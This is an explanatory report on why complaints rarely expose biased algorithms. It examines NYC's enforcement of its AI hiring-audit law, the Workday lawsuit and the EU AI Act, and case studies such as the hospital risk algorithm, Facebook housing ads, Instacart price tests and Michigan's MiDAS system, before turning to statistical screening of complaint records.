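In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review counted two complaints, according to a compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the department told its student journalist it had not yet received any. If that was right, both complaints arrived after the law had been in force for more than a year.

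The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general helpline. Only three of their 12 calls reached the department, because 311 misrouted the rest. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the system did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, and that the online instructions did not explain how to file such a complaint. They write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account of the review matches theirs on the misrouted calls.

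The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies that had published audits. The city had found one problem among them, but the staff found at least 17 potential violations without needing a complainant. These involved, for example, the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and how the company had posted the results. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But companies that publish an audit are probably more careful about the law than companies that ignore it.

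### What the city has changed

The city agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, staff training and a system to track each complaint. It declined to research why there were so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The Comptroller concluded that the law lets the department investigate proactively but that the department rarely does so, whereas Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives it no such power.

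Part of the problem was a lack of money and expertise. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the City Council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) describes an "education-first approach" to businesses and workers. Her successor, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the FTC. *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and that Levine focused early on algorithmic decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes a city strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. The department is therefore better placed to look for violations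 itself, however many complaints it receives.

### Why were there so few complaints?

Applicants may have received no notice, or seen no sign that a tool had harmed them. The helpline may have lost their complaints, or employers may have done little wrong. All four explanations could be partly true.

The helpline was clearly broken, but that cannot explain many missing complaints. If everyone had complained by phone and 311 had lost three calls in four, two recorded complaints would suggest about eight attempts. Twelve test calls are too few for a precise estimate, but even if 311 had lost 95% of calls, two recorded complaints would suggest only about forty attempts over two years. Fixing the helpline is worthwhile, but it would not by itself produce enough complaints to be useful.

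The 17 potential violations are evidence against the idea that employers rarely broke the law's procedures, but they don't show whether the employers' tools were biased. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, though a low ratio does not prove discrimination. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386. The results differ partly because the 53% counts audits rather than ratios, and an audit contains many ratios but needs only one low one to be included.

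The published ratios could understate the problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could actually be below 0.8 under a worst-case assumption about who these applicants were, and 28% under a milder one. Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them, because the figures could be used in a discrimination lawsuit. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

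A lawyer told Columbia News Service that clients had stopped using AI in hiring, partly to avoid the audits. This would reduce complaints even if every employer obeyed the law and no one overlooked a harm, but nobody has measured how many employers did this.

We cannot tell from the evidence whether applicants don't complain because they aren't notified or because they can't see the harm. Few employers posted notices, which fits the first explanation. But a journalism professor told Columbia News Service that applicants receive a rejection, or hear nothing, and do not know why, which fits the second. To find out, employers could add a notice to a random half of their rejection emails, with a link to a body that accepts complaints about the decision itself. If the notified half complained no more often than the rest, lack of notice would not be the main obstacle. The research that the city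 declined to do could have started by asking applicants whether they had seen a notice and what they did next.

### An applicant who inferred it himself

Derek Mobley sued without receiving a notice of this kind. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software that Workday provides to many employers, and he was rejected every time. He submitted one application just before 1 a.m. and received the rejection within an hour, which suggested that no human had read it. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the software blocked him before employers could consider him. Mobley complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 2021, and *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (WSB-TV, 2026) dates his lawsuit to 2023.

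The speed of one rejection proves little, but Mobley also had a long series of outcomes from one provider's software. How much such a series shows depends on an ordinary applicant's chance of success. If applications were independent and each had a 1% chance, as in the graduate scheme described earlier, an ordinary applicant would have a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. If each had a 5% chance, that figure would be 0.6%. Even then, the series could reflect a weak CV rather than discrimination.

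Each employer saw at most its own rejection of Mobley, so complaints against 100 different employers might never have been connected. Local Law 144 has the same weakness, because it places duties on employers, not on the providers whose software they share. Its audits also would not have covered his age and disability claims.

The case has gone further than any complaint under the New York law. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Most of those rejections may have been fair, but the number gives an idea of how many people had a similar experience without suing.

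In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, which the judge called "odd" (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). The case continues, and no court has ruled on whether Workday's hiring tools discriminate.

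### A notice does not show who was treated worse

Recognising discrimination requires comparing how different people were treated, and a notice covers only one side of that comparison. In Gerchick and colleagues' example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. If the women had advanced at the men's rate, ten more of them would have advanced, so about one in six of the 60 rejected women lost out because of the gap. None of them can tell whether she is one of the ten, and all 200 applicants would have received the same notice.

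If a perfect notice raised the pass rate for attribution from 20% to 100% and left the other invented rates from the first section unchanged, 10,000 wrongful rejections would produce an average of four entries in an AI incident database instead of 0.8. A regulator that accepts complaints about symptoms would still receive 25, but all 25 could mention software instead of only five, which would make them easier to group together. A notice might also make more people suspicious, but they would include many people the employer had rejected fairly.

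The audit summary is a better source than the notice because it compares groups. But it gives averages, and the law lets an employer publish results that pool data from other employers using the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used randomly generated scores for imaginary applicants. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the 13 distinct audit reports they read explained enough for a job seeker to act on.

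### Giving reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act normally requires a lender that refuses an application to send an adverse action notice within 30 days. The notice must either state the main reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot just write that the applicant's credit score was too low for its system. If the lender used a credit report, a separate law requires it to name the company that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

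These notices can help someone recognise an error even if she knows nothing about the algorithm. If the stated reason is a missed payment and she has never missed one, she knows what to complain about. The notices are much less helpful for recognising discrimination. A lender might correctly tell an applicant that her credit history is too short, but she can't see whether it approved other people with equally short histories. She also can't see whether its model gives length of history more weight than it needs to and so refuses more people from her ethnic group.

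The CFPB data in the previous section fit this distinction, since the extra complaints from Black neighbourhoods were especially about credit reports, which people can check, and not clearly about loan applications. This evidence is only suggestive, because credit reports also cause trouble outside loan applications and there is no comparable group of refused applicants who received no reasons.

### Notice and explanation in the EU

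The EU's AI Act combines a notice with a right to an explanation. Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system makes decisions about them or helps to make them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. Article 86 lets people ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

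Article 26(11) is harder to avoid than Local Law 144 because it covers even systems that only assist with a decision, whatever weight the employer gives them. A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions, but this exception does not apply to systems that profile people. Software that scores candidates on their personal characteristics usually profiles them.

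Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026, moved the date for Article 26(11) to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list. It did not change the date for Article 86, but that right applies only to high-risk systems, and the package also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Article 86 is therefore unlikely to be much use in practice before December 2027. In the meantime, people can use their existing right under EU data protection law to information about the logic of some fully automated decisions.

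An explanation under Article 86 would help the rejected applicant from the first section if it revealed that the software had marked her down for the year she spent caring for a parent. She could then argue that that year was irrelevant to the job. But she would have to ask for the explanation first, and the article does not entitle her to know how the software scored anyone else. The woman in her fifties who never sees a job advert is worse off because she does not know there was a decision to ask about, even though the Act's list includes systems that target job adverts.

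## How have hidden algorithmic harms come to light?

A notice tells each person only about the decision in her own case. Most hidden algorithmic harms that have become public came to light because someone, seldom a victim, compared how a system treated many people. The table summarises six well-documented cases, all from the United States. The times are approximate because companies rarely announce when a system starts to treat people differently.

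| Case | What those affected could see | Earlier complaints | Who investigated, and with what | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-risk algorithm | Nothing | None known | Academics, with a hospital's patient records | 4 to 6 years after the decisions |
| Facebook housing adverts | Nothing | None known | Journalists and academics, by buying adverts | Up to 2 years for the first finding |
| Instacart price tests | Their own price | None known | Campaigners and volunteers, with screenshots | Up to 3 years |
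| Michigan's MiDAS fraud system | An accusation and a bill, if it arrived | Many appeals and a lawsuit | State auditors and the agency, with appeal results and case files | Over 2 years |
| Apple Card | Their own credit limit and their spouse's | Yes, in public | A regulator, with lending records (it found no unlawful discrimination) | 16 months after the complaints |
| Mortgage approvals | A refusal and the stated reasons | None known to have revealed the gap | Journalists, with public lending records | About 2 years after the decisions |

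### Comparing prices and credit limits

Instacart, a grocery delivery platform, bought Eversight in 2022, whose software let it test different prices on different shoppers. Each shopper saw only her own price. Instacart told retailers on its website that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment", according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). Groundwork, a progressive think tank, investigated the tests with Consumer Reports and the media organisation More Perfect Union.

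In September 2025, the three organisations asked volunteers to put the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop into their Instacart baskets at the same time and send in screenshots. Of the 437 participants, 193 sent usable records. About 74% of the items had more than one price, and for those items the gap between the lowest and highest price averaged 13%. The same basket from a Safeway in Seattle cost some people $114.34 and others $119.85 or $123.93.

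The differences were easy to find once people compared screens. At the Seattle shop, 8% of volunteers saw a price of $3.99 for a box of crackers, 8% saw $4.31, 22% saw $4.69 and 62% saw $4.89. Two volunteers picked at random would have seen different prices about 55% of the time (1 − 0.08² − 0.08² − 0.22² − 0.62² = 0.55). But strangers rarely look up the same box of crackers at the same time, and someone who did notice a difference might think it was due to a sale.

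The cost of the tests to any one household is less clear. Groundwork Collaborative estimated that the differences could reach $1,200 a year for a family of four, but this compares a family that always gets the most expensive basket with one that always gets the cheapest. Instacart said that it assigned prices at random, and the researchers found no meaningful link between prices and shoppers' age, race, gender or income. If the prices were random, a family's high and low prices would partly cancel out. Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025, the same month that the investigation came out. By then it faced a public backlash and an FTC probe, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025).

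Spouses can compare how a company treats them more easily than strangers can. In November 2019, three months after Apple launched a credit card with the bank Goldman Sachs, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said his own limit was ten times his wife's. New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation within days.

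New York's Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state for its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It found no unlawful discrimination against women, though it criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency. Spouses who share their money can still have different debts and credit histories, for instance if one of them has only ever used a card on the other's account. Their complaints could therefore start an investigation but not settle whether the card discriminated. The volunteers who tested Instacart's prices, by contrast, all had the same basket, so a difference in price could only come from the platform.

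### Test purchases on Facebook

People who never saw a housing advert on Facebook could not tell from their own feeds that they had been excluded. The discovery that advertisers could exclude people by race began when a journalist looked at his own data. According to The Markup's *Facebook Quietly Ends Racial Ad Profiling* (2020), Surya Mattu, then at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, worked out in 2015 how to collect the advertising categories that Facebook had put him in. He and a colleague found that Facebook had given them both an African American "ethnic affinity", though neither is Black. ProPublica released a tool that let other people see their categories. A civil rights lawyer, Rachel Goodman, then phoned to point out that advertisers could use the racial categories to break anti-discrimination law.

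In October 2016, ProPublica bought a Facebook advert aimed at house hunters that excluded anyone with an African American, Asian American or Hispanic affinity. Facebook approved it in 15 minutes. It had introduced these affinity categories within the previous two years. The purchase showed that advertisers could use them to discriminate, but did not show whether any landlord had done so.

Facebook promised to block such adverts, and the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) closed an inquiry into the company. In late 2017, ProPublica bought dozens more adverts, this time for rental housing, and excluded groups such as African Americans, Jews and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every advert, nearly all within three minutes, and blamed a technical failure. HUD would not have learned from complaints that the fix had failed, because excluded renters still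 did not see the adverts. In 2020, The Markup found a real employer's advert for healthcare jobs, aimed at people under 55 with an African American affinity. Facebook removed the racial categories about a week after the journalists asked about the advert.

Facebook's own software could also skew who saw an advert, even when the advertiser excluded nobody. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent over $8,500 on adverts to measure this. They gave different job adverts the same target audience and checked who received them. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male, while adverts for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. Housing adverts were also skewed by race.

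To find the cause of the skew, Ali and colleagues made some images over 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the picture. The choice of image continued to affect who received the adverts. This suggests that the cause was Facebook's automated predictions about who would be interested, rather than how people reacted. The researchers ran only a small set of job and housing adverts, so their figures cannot be used to estimate the average skew for real ones.

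Some advertisers did not know about the skew either. ProPublica interviewed several who were surprised to learn that they could not reach a diverse audience even when they tried. The government's case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, grew out of a complaint initiated by HUD's own secretary rather than a victim, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc* page. In June 2022, more than five and a half years after the first test purchase, Meta settled for $115,054, the maximum penalty, and agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in who sees housing adverts.

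In early 2019, Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled Hispanic single mother in New York, sat beside a white friend while both ran the same housing search on Facebook Marketplace. Vargas alleged that her friend saw more adverts, and for homes in better locations. A lower court dismissed her lawsuit, partly because she could not identify the adverts she had not seen. In *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), a Ninth Circuit panel reversed the dismissal by two votes to one, reasoning that her whole claim was that Facebook had concealed those adverts from her.

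The third judge objected that suitable housing might not have been available. He also noted that Vargas had not said whether the extra adverts her friend saw were paid, the only kind advertisers could target. The Ninth Circuit assumed her allegations were true for the appeal, so it did not decide whether Facebook had discriminated. The Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's appeal in February 2024, according to Law360's *Vargas et al v. Facebook, Inc*. ProPublica had published both of its investigations before Vargas ran her search.

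### Paired testing

Vargas and her friend had improvised a version of paired testing, which civil rights groups and officials have long used to detect housing discrimination. An organisation recruits two people and gives them matching incomes, jobs and housing needs, so that they differ only in one trait, such as race. Each contacts the same landlord or estate agent and separately records what happens. The organisation repeats this with many pairs, because a difference in how one pair is treated could have another cause, such as a flat being let between the two visits. ProPublica mentions a 2013 HUD study in which agents showed more homes to white people than to Black, Asian or Hispanic people.

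Testers do not need to feel wronged or guess how other people fared, because the organisation sees how both testers in each pair were treated. They can also go to court in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982) that testers seeking truthful information about available housing could sue.

The main cost is the number of tests. If a system accepts a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of another, a simple comparison of the two needs roughly this many applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level:

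n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Testers need about 385 applications per group to detect a difference between acceptance rates of 50% and 40%. They need about 35,000 per group if the rates are 1% and 0.8%, as at a heavily oversubscribed employer, even though the disadvantaged group's relative chance is the same in both cases. Matching the applicants closely reduces the number. Testers would also need far fewer applications if they could see the software's scores, but they usually see only whether it rejected an application.

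Algorithms also make convincing testers harder to create. A landlord sees a name and a payslip, but a lender's software may use years of borrowing history that a tester cannot invent. Making false statements on a mortgage application can be a crime, so tests of mortgage lenders usually stop at the enquiry stage. Testers must also decide in advance which trait to vary, so pairs that differ only by race would not reveal software that penalises people for spending a year caring for a parent.

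Testing with fictional adverts or applications also raises ethical problems. ProPublica normally forbids its reporters to impersonate anyone, but it made an exception to advertise a fictional flat, and it deleted each advert as soon as Facebook approved it. Test applications can also waste the time of the people who handle them.

### What a hospital's records revealed

Tests from outside can document a disparity, but explaining it usually takes internal records. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used such records from a large academic hospital. The hospital used commercial software to choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex needs extra help from nurses and doctors. Patients whom the software ranked too low received no refusal and may never have known that the programme existed.

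The researchers had risk scores, insurance claims and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

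The software did this because it used a patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested that the difference arose because poverty makes care harder to reach, and because of distrust or discrimination.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation assumed more accurate predictions of health than any real algorithm would make. When the researchers trained their own models, switching from predicting costs to predicting chronic conditions raised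 the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 26.7%.

Doctors could have corrected the scores, because the hospital asked them to consider every patient above the 55th percentile, but their decisions barely changed the outcome. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. A doctor who sees only her own patients is unlikely to notice an average difference of one chronic condition between groups.

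An auditor with all the right records could also have missed the bias. At the median risk score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have concluded that the software was fair. The bias appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' health.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. The manufacturer and the researchers tried making the software predict a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84% on one measure. The software was therefore fairly easy to improve once somebody had found the problem.

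### Mortgage records that lenders must publish

Journalists can study US mortgage decisions without lenders' cooperation because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 makes lenders disclose details of individual applications. These records now include most applicants' race. In *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021), Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner of The Markup analysed more than two million applications from 2019, comparing applicants who were similar on 17 factors, such as income and loan size. Lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants than similar white applicants, and 40% more likely to refuse Latino applicants.

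No applicant could have seen this gap from her own refusal letter. But the analysis had a serious weakness. As lenders' trade associations pointed out, the public records leave out credit scores, so some applicants who looked similar may not have been. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2022), economists at the Federal Reserve, had confidential data that included the scores. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, they found that measures of risk explained most of the gap in refusal rates, leaving a difference of one to two percentage points.

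The public records also do not include the underwriting software's recommendations, so The Markup could not separate the software's effect from that of loan officers. Such data are useful for revealing that one group does worse and for identifying which lenders to investigate, but finding the cause takes more detailed records.

### Monitoring outcomes without waiting for a complaint

US lenders also have to look for such gaps themselves. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and consultants about how lenders do this. Every regulated lender the interviewees described had a team responsible for this work, which is not true of companies in many other industries.

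The interviewees mostly credited the regulators. The CFPB and other financial regulators can examine lenders even when they don't suspect wrongdoing, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission relies almost entirely on individuals' complaints about employers. One lawyer said that avoiding an unpleasant examination mattered more than the risk of a lawsuit.

A typical programme starts by ranking a lender's models by how directly they affect customers. Staff check the inputs of the riskier ones for anything that stands in for race or another protected trait. They then compare outcomes between groups, often using the same kind of ratio as New York's hiring audits. If they find a large gap, they look for another model that predicts repayment about as well but has a smaller gap. Many lenders just remove one input at a time and retrain the model. A few build thousands of candidates and choose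 the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally do not know their customers' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. If half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the probability that the applicant is Black is (0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), or 75%. The method can be wrong about any individual, and lenders have no comparable method for most other traits, such as disability.

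Monitoring takes staff time and sometimes slightly reduces accuracy. Lenders disagree about how much accuracy to give up, and some refuse to give up any. One consultant called the arguments over this "the source of half of my misery in life". Executives can also reject a fairer model if they are willing to take the legal risk.

Lenders' tests have considerable blind spots. One engineer said that lenders mostly test for race and sex because that satisfies regulators, although the law also protects other groups. Another interviewee's firm often did not test models that used ordinary credit data. One lender treated a gap between groups as low-risk if the model's predictions matched each group's past default rates. This resembles the cost check that the hospital software would have passed, and it would not reveal a problem if past lending had itself made some groups more likely to default. Lenders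 also never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, and their records leave out people who never applied.

Black and colleagues did not measure whether these programmes reduce discrimination, and the people they interviewed had reasons to describe their own work favourably. Regulators also keep examinations confidential, so if an examiner finds a harm and the lender fixes it, the harm may never be made public or recorded in an AI incident database.

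The system also depends on political support. In April 2025, a presidential executive order attacked the legal doctrine of disparate impact (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithmic UDAP*). Under this doctrine, a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without a good business reason. The CFPB has since removed the doctrine from its main rule on credit discrimination, so lenders may do less of this monitoring in future.

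### When complaints did lead to discovery

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced an automated system called MiDAS in October 2013. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes an immediate spike in fraud accusations. People who had received benefits could see that something was wrong because the state billed them. Theresa Martin, for example, told Northern Express (*Unemployed and Under Attack*, 2016) that she received a demand for almost $9,000.

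Many of the accused appealed, but each appeal decided only one person's case. In early 2016, the state's Auditor General reviewed the appeal results together and found that only 8% of the fraud findings had been upheld on appeal, as Michigan Public (2016) reported. The auditor also found that the agency had never notified many of the people it accused. Some therefore could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

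The 92% success rate on appeal could have overstated the share of all accusations that were false, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. But when the agency rechecked 22,427 cases, it found no fraud in 20,965 (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

A full review in 2017 covered 62,784 cases and 49,910 people. WCMU's *State unemployment fraud review vindicates over 44-thousand* (2017) reports that 44,000 people were falsely accused. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the accusations. The 44,000 figure and the 85% rate do not match exactly, perhaps because the first counts people and the second counts cases.

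The agency could have found the problem much sooner by counting the appeals it lost, even if no appellant knew that software was involved. If half of all appeals against fraud findings normally succeeded, the chance of the agency losing at least 18 of the first 20 would be about 1 in 5,000.

Complaints nonetheless helped in the MiDAS case. Before the auditor's report came out, victims' lawyers had filed a class action in 2015 and the agency had begun to make staff review fraud findings. The auditor's most striking evidence came from the appeals. But some people lost their chance of compensation because of the delay. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that time limits excluded anyone whose money the state had seized before 9 September 2012.

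Complaints exposed harm faster in Australia. In 2016, the government began a scheme known as Robodebt, which automatically issued debts to welfare recipients by averaging their annual income. Many recipients complained, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman published an investigation in April 2017, but the government kept using the method until late 2019.

In each country, victims received a demand for money that they could check against their own records, and they all disputed it with the same government. Apple Card customers could also see a number that looked wrong, but the hospital's patients and Facebook's house hunters could not. Rachel Goodman's phone call to ProPublica suggests that people who are not victims can also help by reporting harms of this kind. She understood what the system made possible and knew whom to tell. A complaint form that only victims can use would exclude people like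 her.

### The harms that nobody has found

We cannot estimate from these cases how many similar harms remain undiscovered, because investigators found them where they happened to have access. Anyone could buy an advert on Facebook or fill a basket on Instacart, and lenders were legally required to publish their mortgage decisions. No equivalent public data set covers race in car loans or credit cards, so journalists could not repeat The Markup's analysis there even if the racial gap were larger.

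The hospital software is one of many similar products, which together score about 200 million people a year in the United States, by industry estimates. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an evaluation that compared the ten most widely used products on how well they predicted costs. Some of the others may well have had the same flaw, but the researchers had the records to check only one.

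## Can complaint records reveal an algorithm that no complainant mentions?

Regulators can check whether people report a particular symptom unusually often at one company, much as Michigan's agency could have looked for patterns in its lost appeals. Drug regulators have worked this way for decades. Officials can use this method to identify which company to investigate, but not to determine whether an algorithm is responsible.

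### Comparing one lender with the rest

Statisticians call this kind of test disproportionality analysis. The simplest version, the proportional reporting ratio, divides the share of one company's complaints that concern a symptom by the same share at all other companies. In this invented example, the symptom is an unexplained loan refusal.

| | Unexplained refusals | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
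| One lender | 40 (a) | 360 (b) | 400 |
| All other lenders | 300 (c) | 9,700 (d) | 10,000 |

[a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (40 / 400) / (300 / 10,000) = 0.10 / 0.03 ≈ 3.3

At the rate seen elsewhere, about 12 of the lender's 400 complaints would have concerned unexplained refusals, but 40 did. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two is about 2.4 to 4.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This excess can be detected even if none of the 40 people mentions software.

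The official does not need to know how many customers each lender has. Some kinds of under-reporting also leave the ratio unchanged. If this lender's customers were half as willing to complain about anything, the regulator would have 20 refusals among 200 complaints, and the ratio would still be 3.3. But if only its refused applicants were unusually reluctant to complain, perhaps because they blamed themselves, the ratio would be too low.

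A high ratio does not prove that the lender refuses more people than its competitors do. If the lender improved its call centre and its other complaints fell from 360 to 180, the ratio would rise to about 6 without any increase in complaints about refusals. Residents of different neighbourhoods also complain about different things, as the CFPB found in 2021, so the ratio depends partly on where a lender's customers live.

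Even if the excess of unexplained refusals is real, the same 40 complaints could have several causes. The lender may have installed a new scoring model, its managers may have stopped lending to self-employed people, or a careless clerk may be leaving the reasons out of refusal letters.

To tell whether a clerk, a policy or a model caused the refusals, an investigator would need the lender's records. If a clerk is to blame, the same person should have handled most of the 40 files. If a policy is to blame, it should appear in written instructions and affect everyone it describes. If refusals jumped at every branch on the day the lender installed a new model, the model is the most likely cause, and the investigator can run old applications through both versions to see which decisions change. She would also need the total number of applications to turn a count of complaints into a rate of harm.

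The test can miss a fault that many companies share. Suppose half of all lenders, accounting for half of all complaints, use the same flawed model. Unexplained refusals make up 10% of complaints about these lenders and 3% of complaints about the rest. A lender that uses the model would have a ratio of only about 1.5, because half of the complaints in the comparison group concern lenders with the same flaw. Comparing all the lenders that use the model with those that don't would give a ratio of 3.3, but the regulator would need to know which lenders use it. Cobalt Intelligence, a business newsletter, lists 15 fields in the CFPB's public database, which include the company, product, issue, date and ZIP code but not the software involved.

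### Why the method suits drug safety

Evans, Waller and Davis described the proportional reporting ratio in 2001, using reports from the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which health professionals report suspected side effects. They counted a drug and symptom pair as a signal if it had at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared result suggesting that chance was an unlikely explanation. They found 481 signals for 15 recently marketed drugs. About 70% were side effects that doctors already recognised, 13% were probably due to the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation. The recognised side effects suggest that the method can find real ones, although doctors may be more likely to report a reaction they already know about.

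A doctor can report inflamed eyes in a patient on a new antibiotic without knowing how the drug could cause them, or even being sure that it did. The prescription names the drug, and staff file each symptom under a standard term, so similar reports from different doctors are grouped together.

A rejected borrower can describe what happened to her as well as a patient can describe a symptom, but her refusal letter gives only the lender's name. The name and version of the scoring model would be the equivalent of the drug's name. If lenders printed a code for the model on every refusal letter, she could copy it onto a complaint form without knowing what it meant.

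### The General Motors ignition switch

Car owners can name the product too, but US regulators still failed for years to connect complaints about General Motors' ignition switches. In some of the company's small cars, such as the Chevrolet Cobalt, the key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. The New York Times later counted more than 260 complaints since 2003 about these cars switching off on the road. General Motors began recalling the cars only in February 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

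An official at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, came close to finding the defect in 2007 by proposing an investigation into crashes in which the airbags had not opened. A panel at the agency decided there was no clear trend, and staff reached the same conclusion in 2010. Both considered the airbag failures separately from the complaints about stalling. To connect the two, they had to know that the airbags switched off when the key left the "run" position. A Wisconsin state trooper had made that connection in a 2007 report on a fatal crash, and the agency had a copy.

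Screening was also weak. A 2015 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that one employee did the first review of every complaint, hundreds a day, and set aside about 90% of them.

In 2006, a General Motors engineer approved an improved switch but kept the old part number, which made the pattern harder to see. Later investigators could not understand why only the older cars failed. The explanation emerged in 2013, after an engineer working for a dead driver's family bought a replacement switch and found that it differed from the one in the driver's car.

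A lender can change its scoring model just as quietly, and if it deletes the old version, nobody can make a similar comparison. The case also suggests that regulators should look for combinations of symptoms. For example, faulty identity-checking software might lead to complaints about refused loans in one department's files and about frozen accounts in another's.

### Searching the text of complaints

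The categories on a complaint form cover only the problems its designers expected. People may describe other symptoms in their own words, and researchers can analyse this text by computer in several ways. A topic model finds words that tend to occur together, such as "overdraft", "fee" and "balance", without anyone choosing the groups in advance. A classifier learns from labelled examples how to sort new complaints. A language model can often sort them from a written description of each category.

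Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief*, combined a topic model with a classifier to predict which complaints to the CFPB would end with the company paying the customer. Their main data set had 176,942 complaints about bank accounts, of which about 15% led to a payment. Given one complaint that led to a payment and one that did not, their system scored the first higher 78% of the time. A simpler method based on word frequencies did so 69% of the time.

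Which company received a complaint was the strongest single predictor of the response. Bank of America typically paid in 30% to 50% of cases, while Capital One generally paid in fewer than 15%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such differences could help regulators spot operational problems at particular banks. But a bank that often pays may just be more generous, and using payments as a sign of harm would miss the victims of a bank that never compensates them.

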